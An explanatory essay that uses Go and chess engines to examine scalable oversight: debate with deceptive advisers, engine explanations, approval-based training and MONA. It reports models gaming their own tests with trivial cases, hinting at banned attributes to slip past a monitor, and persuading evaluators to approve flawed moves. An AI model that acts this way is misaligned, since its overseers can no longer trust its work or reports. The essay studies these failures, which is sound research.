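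Accounts from 2026 suggest that players often don't find the reason behind an engine's move. Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) describes players who train to reproduce an engine's moves as closely as they can, even when its thinking "remains mysterious to them". Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, believes that even top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind the engines' moves, according to a magazine feature excerpted by Graham in *Article*.

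Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo's moves match an engine's choice more than 37% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence that he copies engines, because professionals since 1950 matched KataGo about 40% of the time in the first 60 moves, and most of them had never seen a superhuman engine. Many moves are obvious to both people and engines, and the percentage also depends on the engine and the part of the game used for the comparison.

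Morse thinks players have learned at least one general lesson. He tells Lantz that they learned from the engines that a player can leave any pattern at any point if something elsewhere on the board matters more, although they had expected to copy the engines' new patterns. This is compatible with Nam's view, since players can know this without knowing when to leave.

Morse also thinks judgement is the main difference between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo. He thinks Shin Jin-seo calculates at least as well as KataGo, but may be unable to tell which of two very different positions is better if, for example, he leads by eight points in one and nine in the other. Wu gave a similar account of why a move like move 37 is hard to explain.

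In 2026 Shin Jin-seo won two of three serious games against KataGo, starting with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. Morse says FineArt, another superhuman engine, wins about 90% of casual games against professionals at that handicap. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two of three about 3% of the time. But he is much stronger than most professionals, and KataGo wasn't using all its features, so the result doesn't show how much people have improved in general.

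The second game shows how useful memorised moves can be. Shin Jin-seo and KataGo played a long and very complicated joseki that filled a whole corner. According to Morse, KataGo treated the fight as difficult for its opponent, but Shin had already learned the answers from KataGo. He kept much of his lead and left less empty space in which to go wrong. He still had to win a fight in the late middle game by himself.

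He won the third game by 11.5 points, so he gave up only about seven points of his initial advantage over the whole game. No memorised sequence lasts that long. This is better evidence of skill beyond the opening than his choice of joseki, although it is only one game, and a player with a large lead can safely avoid complications.

Shin Jin-seo lost the first game, which KataGo opened with a strange approach to a corner. He took the move as a sign that KataGo would try to exploit him instead of playing the best moves, so he defended too much and later attacked too hard to make up for it. Morse also thought at first that KataGo was in its special mode for handicap games. That mode was probably off, since he says the sponsors may switch it on next year. If so, the world's best player and an experienced teacher both misread an odd-looking move from an engine that professionals had studied with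 for years.

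## Can arguments or explanations help a weaker player judge stronger advice?

Professionals who study with an engine still have to trust its evaluations. A much weaker player has no way to check the advice, which might be mistaken or even dishonest. Researchers have tried to help such a player by having two strong advisers argue against each other, or by explaining the advice.

### Judging one line of play instead of the whole tree

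*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses Go to illustrate the idea of opposing advisers. A novice can't assess a move that AlphaZero recommends, but a second copy of AlphaZero can play its best reply, the first copy can reply to that, and so on to the end of the game. The novice then only has to check that both sides followed the rules and count the score.

Suppose White's adviser must choose between moves A and B. Each number below is White's final lead in points. White chooses between the two continuations in each row.

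| White's move | Black's reply | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | +3 | −6 |
| A | a2 | +1 | −4 |
| B | b1 | +12 | +5 |
| B | b2 | −2 | −7 |

Black's best answer to A is a2, and White then wins by one point. Black's best answer to B is b2, and White then loses by at least two. So A is correct, although B can lead to the biggest win in the table. A judge who sees only A, a2 and the one-point win has seen just one of eight endings, but it is still good evidence for A because a strong opponent would have found any reply that beat it. If the adviser had recommended B, the judge would have seen Black answer with b2 and win.

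The saving grows quickly in longer games. With 35 legal moves per turn, there are about 2.8 quadrillion possible sequences of ten moves, and the judge needs to see only one.

But the opponent has to be strong, because if Black mistakenly answers B with b1, the judge sees White win by 12 and accepts the wrong move. Irving and colleagues therefore want evenly matched debaters, such as two copies of the same network. However, two copies also share blind spots, such as KataGo's weakness with large groups, so the judge may never see the winning attack.

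The same method can settle questions outside games. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, and Bob knows there are six. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime.

1. Alice has to split her claim, so she says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second figure.
2. Alice says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob again disputes the second figure.
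3. Alice says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the second figure once more.
4. Alice has to name the prime, and she picks 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Doubling the range adds only one step. More generally, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go when the number of turns is limited. A judge who checks a single answer without hearing an opponent can settle only problems in NP, which computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

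These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The original scheme could require the honest side to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

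In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, a neural network acted as the judge and had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two programs that could see the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels. Accuracy in these debates fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to name its digit in advance. A chess adviser makes a similar commitment by naming a specific move rather than only recommending active play.

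### When the judge can't assess the end of the line

A novice can count the score of a finished game, but a debate shown to a person will usually stop before the game ends. In a game against Stockfish, AlphaZero sacrificed a knight and was behind on material for about 20 moves. If a debate about the sacrifice had stopped after five moves, a judge who counted material would have rejected a good move. A stronger judge might have noticed Stockfish's exposed king, but that takes some of the expertise the debate was supposed to replace.

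Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that the question is too hard to settle in the time available. If the limit is 100 moves, a debater can claim that the game will last longer and prove it by surviving 100 moves. Admitting that the question can't be settled is better than giving a wrong verdict, but it doesn't help a player who has to choose a move now.

Playing the game out is also a poor way to judge quiet moves like move 37. One game between perfect players would show whether a move wins, but real engines make small errors, so the better move sometimes loses. If one move wins 52% of the time and another 50%, you would need about 9,800 games with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

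Human judges also tend to rate an argument as stronger when they already agree with its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A player who has learned never to give up a queen may need a lot of persuading that it is right this time, but the debate shows them only one line of play.

### Advisers who may be lying

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying dishonest advice in chess. A player would be randomly assigned a much stronger program as an adviser, either a friendly one that aims to help the player win or a deceptive one that aims to make the player lose. The player would know the chance of getting each kind but not which one is advising. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then keep it or switch to a suggested move. Programs would play every role at first so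 that they could train on millions of games, and people could take over as the player later.

Whether to follow such advice depends on what the player could gain or lose. Suppose a friendly adviser raises the player's expected score by 0.05 and a deceptive one lowers it by 0.30. Following the advice blindly then raises the expected score only if the probability that the adviser is friendly exceeds 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. A player in a nearly lost position has little left to lose, so even a suspicious one should probably follow the advice. Miller and colleagues want to exclude such positions from the test because they reveal little about how to judge advice.

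Friendly advisers can have trouble convincing a player, because strong moves can look bizarre and a deceptive adviser can say anything an honest one can. Miller and colleagues conclude that a friendly adviser may have to suggest moves that both are strong and look strong to the player. Their paper is a proposal and reports no results.

People have tried this on a small scale. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game organised on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning. A player named Alex consulted three stronger players in an online chat. Zane gave honest advice, while the other two secretly tried to make Alex lose. A second game used the same format with different people.

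| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Advised player | Alex, roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | One honest, two deceptive, up to about 1500–1600 | One honest, two deceptive, about 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12 bot, perhaps 1200–1300 | Komodo 10 bot, officially 1400 |
| Time limit | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Result | Win | Loss |
| Player's guess about who was lying | Wrong, with 70% confidence | Right |

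(Ratings for the first game are Zane's estimates on the US Chess Federation's scale. Chess.com's ratings are on another scale, and those of its bots are inflated.)

The Elo formula gives a player rated 850 an expected score of 0.09 against an opponent rated 1250, so Alex's win suggests that the advice helped. But the bot gave away several pawns. The deceptive advisers had mostly suggested good moves at first to win Alex's trust, and the one Alex trusted most, aphyer, never got a chance to do serious damage.

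At move 21 Zane, an honest adviser, recommended moving the queen to d5. Aphyer, a dishonest one, privately thought this was the best move but made up a worry that the queen might get trapped there. Alex chose a safer queen move. An engine later showed that Zane's advice was wrong because the queen really could have been trapped, as Aphyer had warned. At move 30 Zane suggested a sacrifice that would lead to a simple winning endgame, and everyone distrusted it. Zane wondered afterwards whether he should have avoided suggesting moves that looked suspicious, even when they seemed right.

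Alex mostly compared the suggested moves and spent little effort working out who was lying. This worked reasonably well, and Alex reported that choosing between suggestions was much easier than finding a good move alone. The second game shows that spotting a liar isn't enough. Max said afterwards that he was sure one adviser, Blake, had been lying, but at move 22 he had followed Blake's advice to capture a rook. White took his queen on the next move. The honest adviser had insisted the capture was a terrible blunder, but Max was short of time.

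A beginner could have understood that refutation, since it was only one move long. A strict debate, in which the opponent must show a reply on the board, might have saved him. But two games are too few to show how well people judge advice in general, or how much the gap in skill matters, and Zane never organised a third.

In *AI debate*, Richard Willis (2023) posted written arguments between an honest and a deceptive chess adviser and asked LessWrong readers to choose a move. In one position, three readers who explained their choice all preferred the deceptive adviser's queen exchange. Their ratings ranged from about 1450 on Chess.com to 2100 on the US federation's scale. The test was hard because the two moves were close in strength. Two of the readers complained that they couldn't follow the long variations. The weakest player had leaned towards the honest adviser, but switched because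 its line was impossible to verify. This player said that any line longer than about three moves could hide a trap.

In another position, the honest adviser recommended a pawn move that gave White an advantage of about two pawns, while the deceptive adviser recommended one that left White two pawns worse. One reader questioned both at length and chose the deceptive adviser with 75% confidence. The reader had accepted a claim that Black couldn't safely capture a pawn, and never asked the honest adviser about that capture.

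In that position, Willis's advisers answered only the reader's questions and didn't respond to each other, so the honest one couldn't object. The result therefore isn't quite a failure of debate as Irving and colleagues describe it. If the two advisers had played the position out, the honest one could have made the capture. But even after looking six moves further with an engine's help, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning, so the debate would have had to continue well beyond the capture.

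### Does an explanation give the engine's reason?

An explanation might help a player who has only one adviser. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) tested whether engine-based reasons could improve people's play in chess endgames. The paper distinguishes an explanation of how a program works from a rationale, which is a reason in ordinary language that fits the situation but needn't describe the program's inner workings.

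At the time, Stockfish scored a position by adding up more than 100 weighted terms, such as how many moves a side has and whether a pawn can safely advance. Das and Chernova's program put these terms on a common scale, picked the ones that mattered most for a move, and inserted them into prepared sentences. A second version also used knowledge from chess experts, since Stockfish's terms left out some things that are important to tell a learner, such as checkmate.

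In a study lasting several days, people who received rationales from the second version did significantly better than two comparison groups without rationales. Das and Chernova measured performance by how often participants won and how their moves ranked among the alternatives. They conclude that the rationales taught participants something they could use without help. Some of the benefit may have come from the experts' additions rather than from the engine.

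These rationales leave out much of the reason for the engine's choice, because Stockfish chooses a move by searching ahead and the terms only describe a position. A sentence about a passed pawn may be accurate even if the engine chose the move because every alternative loses a rook four moves later. Current versions of Stockfish no longer have such terms to put into sentences.

Language models can write more varied explanations, but Press and Golubev found that these are often superficial. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, LoGos, to play Go and discuss its moves. On 1,000 test positions, LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a program that imitates top amateurs and professionals.

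Several top amateur players then checked a sample of LoGos's moves and explanations. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Explanation | Good moves | Bad moves | Share of moves that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 | 97% |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 | 98% |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 | 93% |

LoGos's moves were good 96.5% of the time, but only about 55% of its explanations were correct. Go has more than 600 terms for patterns of stones, and LoGos sometimes used the wrong one. A student who looked up that term would study a shape that wasn't on the board. Other explanations were too vague to be wrong, such as "establishing strong positional influence" in the opening.

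The table also suggests that the quality of an explanation is a poor guide to the quality of the move. Of the 40 moves with incorrect explanations, 37 were good, so even a reader who could spot every incorrect explanation would usually have been wrong to reject the move. However, the sample included only eight bad moves, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

LoGos's training probably explains much of the gap. Ma and colleagues first used KataGo to choose moves for about 10 million positions, then used a fixed template to turn its output into analyses that ended with the chosen move. Later training rewarded LoGos for matching KataGo's preferred moves and estimating the chance of winning accurately. It did not reward correct explanations, so misnaming a shape reduced the reward only if it led to a worse move.

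A correct explanation may not be the reason LoGos chose the move. LoGos writes its analysis before naming a move, so the analysis could influence the choice, but the amateurs checked only whether it described the position accurately. Researchers could test its influence by changing a statement in the analysis, such as which group is weak, and seeing whether LoGos then chooses a different move.

For teaching, it may not matter whether an explanation is the engine's real reason. Players can use Nunn's rules for queen against rook even though the rules don't describe how a tablebase finds its moves. The real reason matters more when someone has to decide whether to trust a move, because a capable adviser can write a plausible reason for a bad move. Willis persuaded his reader this way. An explanation that names a specific reply gives the player something to check, regardless of who wrote it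 or why.

### When the best move is poor advice

A player can lose by accepting a good move. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) note in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* that players often copy an engine's move and then find they can't follow it up.

Suppose an engine's top move gives an expected score of 0.70 if the player finds the right continuation and 0.20 otherwise, while a simpler move gives 0.60 either way. The top move is better advice only if the player has more than an 80% chance of finding the continuation.

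Hamade and colleagues built engines that take a weaker partner into account. In one of their games, each side has a strong engine and a weak one that can't consult each other, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them plays. The weak engine is Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, here those rated about 1100 on the chess site Lichess. One strong engine, the Expector, considers who might play the next two moves and picks the move with the best average result.

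The Expector's team scored 66.5% against a team led by Leela Chess Zero, although Leela won most of their games in ordinary chess. On average, the Expector's moves gave up 0.21 percentage points more winning chance than Leela's. But its partner gave up 0.84 points less per move than Leela's partner, which more than made up for the Expector's weaker moves.

Part of that difference came from traps the Expector set for the weak player on the other team, so the 66.5% doesn't measure only how easy its moves are for its partner to follow.

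In another game, hand and brain, the strong engine names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. The best engine in this game searched ahead using only Maia's judgement. It scored 60% against Leela's team, but less than 1% against Leela in ordinary chess. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described adjusting to weaker human partners in the same way, by picking slightly worse moves that suit them.

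An adviser also has to know who will follow the advice. Hamade and colleagues paired the Expector with 23 programs that each imitated a particular Lichess player, but the Expector planned for a generic player of similar strength. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23. Another of their engines, trained alongside Maia, lost when its partner was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia. All the partners were programs, and nobody has yet shown that people would benefit in the same way.

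### Proofs that software can check

Mathematicians can sometimes accept a machine's work without trusting the machine or following its argument. Language models such as DeepSeek-Prover write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes them as 2k and 2m and shows that their sum is 2(k + m). The software confirms that each line follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. It checks proofs thousands of lines long in the same way, even when they look strange.

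Irving and colleagues consider how debate could handle a long proof the judge doesn't understand. One debater claims the first error is in a particular lemma, the other defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. The judge may be able to check this inference without knowing what its terms mean. But the judge relies on a debater to find the error, and a person may miss a subtle flaw even in one step. Proof-checking software examines every step, so it doesn't need a debater to locate the error.

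A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. If a theorem begins "for every even prime number greater than 2", the software will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such number exists. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so a mathematician can often check it without reading the proof. As with a tablebase, they then know the result is true but may not know why, and they would have to study the proof to use its idea elsewhere.

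Chess moves rarely come with a certificate like this. A forced checkmate in three moves has one, because a player can go through every reply. A complete proof for a quiet move would have to cover an enormous number of continuations. Hamade and colleagues point out that evaluating game trees in general probably lies outside NP, so some correct evaluations would have no short proof that anyone could check quickly.

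## What happens if a system is rewarded only for moves its evaluators approve?

AlphaGo and AlphaZero could learn moves that nobody understood because the rules of the game determined who had won. Most tasks that people want AI systems to do have no such rules, so developers often train language models on human ratings. People score or compare the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo this way, move 37 would have needed approval from people who at first thought it was a data-entry error.

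### Rating a move without knowing why it is good

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from advanced AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They illustrate how hard it is to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors by imagining a person trying to judge one of AlphaGo's moves. That person can report only how good the move looks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that such feedback may reward behaviour that looks good but isn't, such as giving misleading information or telling users what they want to hear.

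Suppose a system is choosing among three moves, and an evaluator rates each out of ten. The numbers are invented.

| Move | Chance of winning | Rating on sight | Rating after the system argues for the move | Rating with full understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar extension | 55% | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Strange but good shoulder hit | 60% | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Attack with a hidden flaw | 35% | 5 | 9 | 3.5 |

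Training typically makes a move more likely if its rating is above the system's current average, and less likely if it is below. If the system starts by playing each move a third of the time, its average rating on sight is 5. The extension is two points above that and the shoulder hit two points below, so the system starts playing the extension more and the shoulder hit less. As the average rises towards 7, the other two moves fall further below it, until the system plays almost nothing but the extension. The shoulder hit's better chance of winning makes no difference, because the training doesn't depend on who wins.

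Letting the system argue for its moves raises the evaluators' rating of the shoulder hit to 6, but it raises their rating of the flawed attack to 9. The system then learns to play the attack and to argue for it well.

This can happen even when evaluators aren't gullible. Suppose 100 weak moves each give a 40% chance of winning, and the evaluator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The most overrated move will typically look about 25 points better than it is, which puts it at about 65%, above a good move correctly rated at 60%. The more moves or arguments a system can try, the more likely it is that the top-rated one ranks first because of an error.

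### Amplified oversight

Shah and colleagues use the term "amplified oversight" for attempts to get better ratings with the help of AI. The goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons for its output and could reflect without limit on the right decision. For example, even an expert lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages. But if a second AI system points to a few lines it considers flawed, the lawyer can quickly judge whether they are. Debate works on the same principle.

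Games show why the definition includes reflection as well as reasons. Anyone who knew that a bug had caused Deep Blue's random rook move would have stopped looking for a deep idea behind it. But KataGo misjudges a large group in some positions, and an evaluator who knew its reasons there would still have to work out that they were wrong.

The results so far are mixed. Shah and colleagues report that people who used AI-written critiques caught more bugs in code than people working alone. But *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that people working with one such critic, CriticGPT, did no better than CriticGPT by itself, and that debate has helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

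### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep a system from learning plans that its evaluators don't understand, rather than to improve the evaluators' judgement. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They are most concerned about multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later one.

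Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

so a win at the end of a game also strengthens the early moves that led to it. This is how a system can learn a move whose benefit appears a hundred moves later. It is also how a system can learn to tamper with its own evaluation. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead maximises

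reward now + approval

where approval is the evaluator's forecast of how much the action will help later. The evaluator may listen to the system's explanation or spend weeks on research, but must not see how the action actually turns out.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. Another model scored these for correctness, with no instructions about how much of the problem the tests covered. The first model then wrote a program and was scored on how many of its own tests the program passed. The researchers used the same scores to train it with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, doing ten runs of each.

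With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. David Lindner, one of the researchers, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2025). If the task is to count something in a list, the test can be an empty list with the answer zero, and the program can always return zero. This model got higher measured scores than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept out of training.

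An example with invented scores shows why. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 for correctness and the model's program then passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program passes them all. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the correctness score, so it favours the trivial tests, 1.8 to 1.6. At the first step, when the model writes the tests, MONA uses only the correctness score and favours the thorough ones.

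This depends on thorough tests scoring a little higher. Filan objected that a trivial test can be correct, and then MONA gives the model no reason to avoid it. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably also had some preference for comprehensive tests, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. He considers this preference realistic, since a human reviewer would also find a set of trivial tests odd, even without suspecting a trick.

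MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. The model sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Persuading an evaluator to overrate a move also takes only one step, so MONA alone wouldn't stop a system from learning the flawed attack in the table.

Approval also has to be independent of results. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only the summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, although a monitor penalised any mention of it. MONA prevented this, but the hints returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries.

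Someone who judges a Go move by having engines play out the position also bases approval on results. This is safe in Go, where winning is exactly what the player wants, but not in tasks where a system can score well without doing what people want.

### The plans that MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained with MONA won't learn good plans that its evaluators can't understand. They think move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" for such a system to learn.

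MONA's designers are willing to give up strange plans with high scores because, outside games, such a plan may be either a discovery or a way of exploiting a faulty measure, and they don't expect people to be able to tell which. Suppose 90% of these plans are discoveries worth 10 units each and the other 10% each do 200 units of harm. The average plan is then worth −11 units, so it is better to give them all up. If the harmful plans each did only 20 units of harm, the average would be +7 and giving them all up would be a mistake. In early 2025 the designers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought the possible harm was still limited. They designed it for much more capable systems.

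In their blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah expect that limiting a system to plans people understand would lose less than one might think. They point out that such a system could still work faster and on a larger scale than people, or devise a new plan and explain why it would work.

Move 37 is a poor example of what a system loses when it is rewarded only for approved moves, since AlphaGo had other moves that were about as good. Filan also doubts that the best players would have rejected it. When Lee came back to the board and saw the move, he thought hard about it rather than treating it as a blunder. Filan expects a 5-dan amateur would have rated the move low, but a top professional might have rated it high. He considers some of the engines' opening moves better examples. They look bad because there seems to be an obvious way to punish them, and it can take ten moves of play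 to see that the punishment fails. An evaluator who can look that far ahead may not need to be a stronger player to approve of them.

How much playing strength the system loses also depends on what the evaluator has to predict. Suppose a sacrifice gives a 70% chance of winning if the engine plays on but only 20% if the evaluator takes over, while a simpler move gives 55% and 50%. An evaluator who asks "How well could I do from here?" will reject the sacrifice. One who asks how useful it will be to the engine may approve it, but only after seeing why it works. Farquhar and colleagues consider the first question safer but probably too restrictive, and expect that the second will often be the right one.

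### Should the evaluator defer to a stronger player?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has described a level of skill at which an objection like Redmond's would be no reason to doubt a move. He calls a system efficient relative to a person if that person can't predict its mistakes. If the person thinks such a system has overlooked a better move, they should assume the move isn't better.

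Few real systems are efficient, in the sense of making no predictable mistakes. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives perfect tic-tac-toe players as an example, but says that even chess programs far stronger than any human are not yet so advanced that every apparent mistake must actually be a good move. An endgame tablebase is efficient for the endings and rules it covers. KataGo isn't, because an amateur who has learned to exploit its blind spot can predict the mistake many moves ahead. A high win rate doesn't establish efficiency, because a system that makes few mistakes can still make predictable ones.

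Efficiency also reflects how skilled a system is at pursuing its aims, not whether those aims are right. Even though AlphaGo was a strong player, someone who wanted to win by as many points as possible would have been right to object to its slack endgame moves. Similarly, a very capable system trained on a faulty measure may be excellent at raising that measure, and an evaluator who dismisses their own objection to its behaviour may be dismissing the only sign that the measure is wrong.

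Deference is especially unhelpful from someone whose ratings train the system. An evaluator who assumes that the stronger player is always right will approve all three moves in the table, and the system will learn nothing from the ratings. It can be reasonable to defer to a finished Go engine because wins and losses have already corrected its play, but a system trained only on approval has had no such correction.

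### Would it cost much to require an explanation?

Wu's comments on move 37 replied to the LessWrong question *What was so great about move 37*. The questioner suggests that requiring an AI system's strategies to be explainable might not carry a large "safety tax", or loss of performance for the sake of safety, because people can understand most machine-made strategies once someone explains them properly. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had an easily understood strategy of giving early resources to supporting characters, who normally have low priority.

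The questioner's hardest case besides move 37 is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than human intuition can. But nobody has studied protein folding the way Lee studied Go, so we don't know how much of its predictions a human expert could understand.

If Wu is right that words can't usefully explain move 37, a strict rule requiring an explanation would have excluded the move, but AlphaGo would have lost almost nothing. The harm from such a rule depends on how much better the best move is than the best one someone can explain.

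Small gaps can add up, though. Wu says that engines often suggest moves that are only very slightly better on average than the ones professionals would consider. If excluding such moves lowered an engine's winning chance by 0.2 percentage points each time, it would lose about 20 points over 100 moves, and its chance of beating an unrestricted copy would fall from 50% to roughly 30%. The loss would matter much less against people. Wu notes that a small opening advantage means little in human games because so much can change later. An explanation requirement may therefore do little harm to a system that only has to outperform people, but much more to one that competes with unrestricted systems.

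Nobody has found a method that a person could follow to win the positions with the longest tablebase wins. In those positions, an engine that played only moves a grandmaster could explain would probably draw instead of winning.

One commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues proposed that evaluators should prefer many small steps that each make sense over one leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct. This would suit mathematics, where one can usually write out a proof in more detail. It would help less with move 37, where the hard part is judging the resulting positions rather than following the steps.

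### Is judging easier than producing?

MONA can produce a system much better than its evaluators only if they can recognise good plans that they couldn't have devised. Lindner is optimistic because he often reads a student's research proposal and recognises a great idea that he wouldn't have thought of himself. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, also thinks that evaluation is generally easier than generation. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputes that it generally is.

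Judging a piece of work can be easier or harder than producing it. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. But anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, while Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Shah and colleagues allow for both possibilities. They compare judging and producing to the problem classes NP and P, but add that some of an AI system's behaviour may be too difficult for people even to evaluate.

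Chess has both kinds of problem. A forced checkmate is much easier to verify than to find, but the same isn't true of a quiet move. A player who could judge every position perfectly could also play perfectly, by judging the position after each legal move and choosing the best. Perfect judging therefore can't be much easier than perfect play. Imperfect judging may still be easier than finding a good move, as Alex found when choosing between the advisers' suggestions. But the grandmaster who rejected AlphaZero's pawn move to a4 had thought of the move and misjudged it.

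AI assistance can't always make judging easier. Shah and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments, which break a claim into many smaller ones. One of these is false, but neither debater knows which. With 100 smaller claims, an honest debater who can only guess will show the judge the false one about 1% of the time. An argument about a quiet Go move could fail in the same way if a long sequence contained a small error that neither side could locate.

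The engines' games can't settle the dispute, because developers trained the engines on game results, not on human approval of their moves. AlphaGo's policy network first learned by imitating moves from human games, but people didn't rate the moves it chose. We therefore don't know whether training on approval would have led AlphaGo to the same moves.

Filan proposed testing this by training a Go engine with MONA, using approval from a program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, and measuring how much better than the amateur the engine became. Lindner called this a great proposal, though he didn't think DeepMind should invest in it at that point.

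Suppose the amateur's rating of each move equals the true chance of winning if two such amateurs play out the rest of the game. An engine that always picks the top-rated move will do at least as well against such opponents as the amateur does. It can do better because it compares every legal move, including ones the amateur would overlook. But it will reject a sacrifice that the amateur couldn't follow up. Real ratings also contain errors, so the engine will tend to pick moves that the amateur overrates.

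Researchers could go further by having the improved engine rate moves for the next one, then repeating the process. AlphaZero improved in much this way. After enough rounds, no human evaluator would understand why a move had received its rating.
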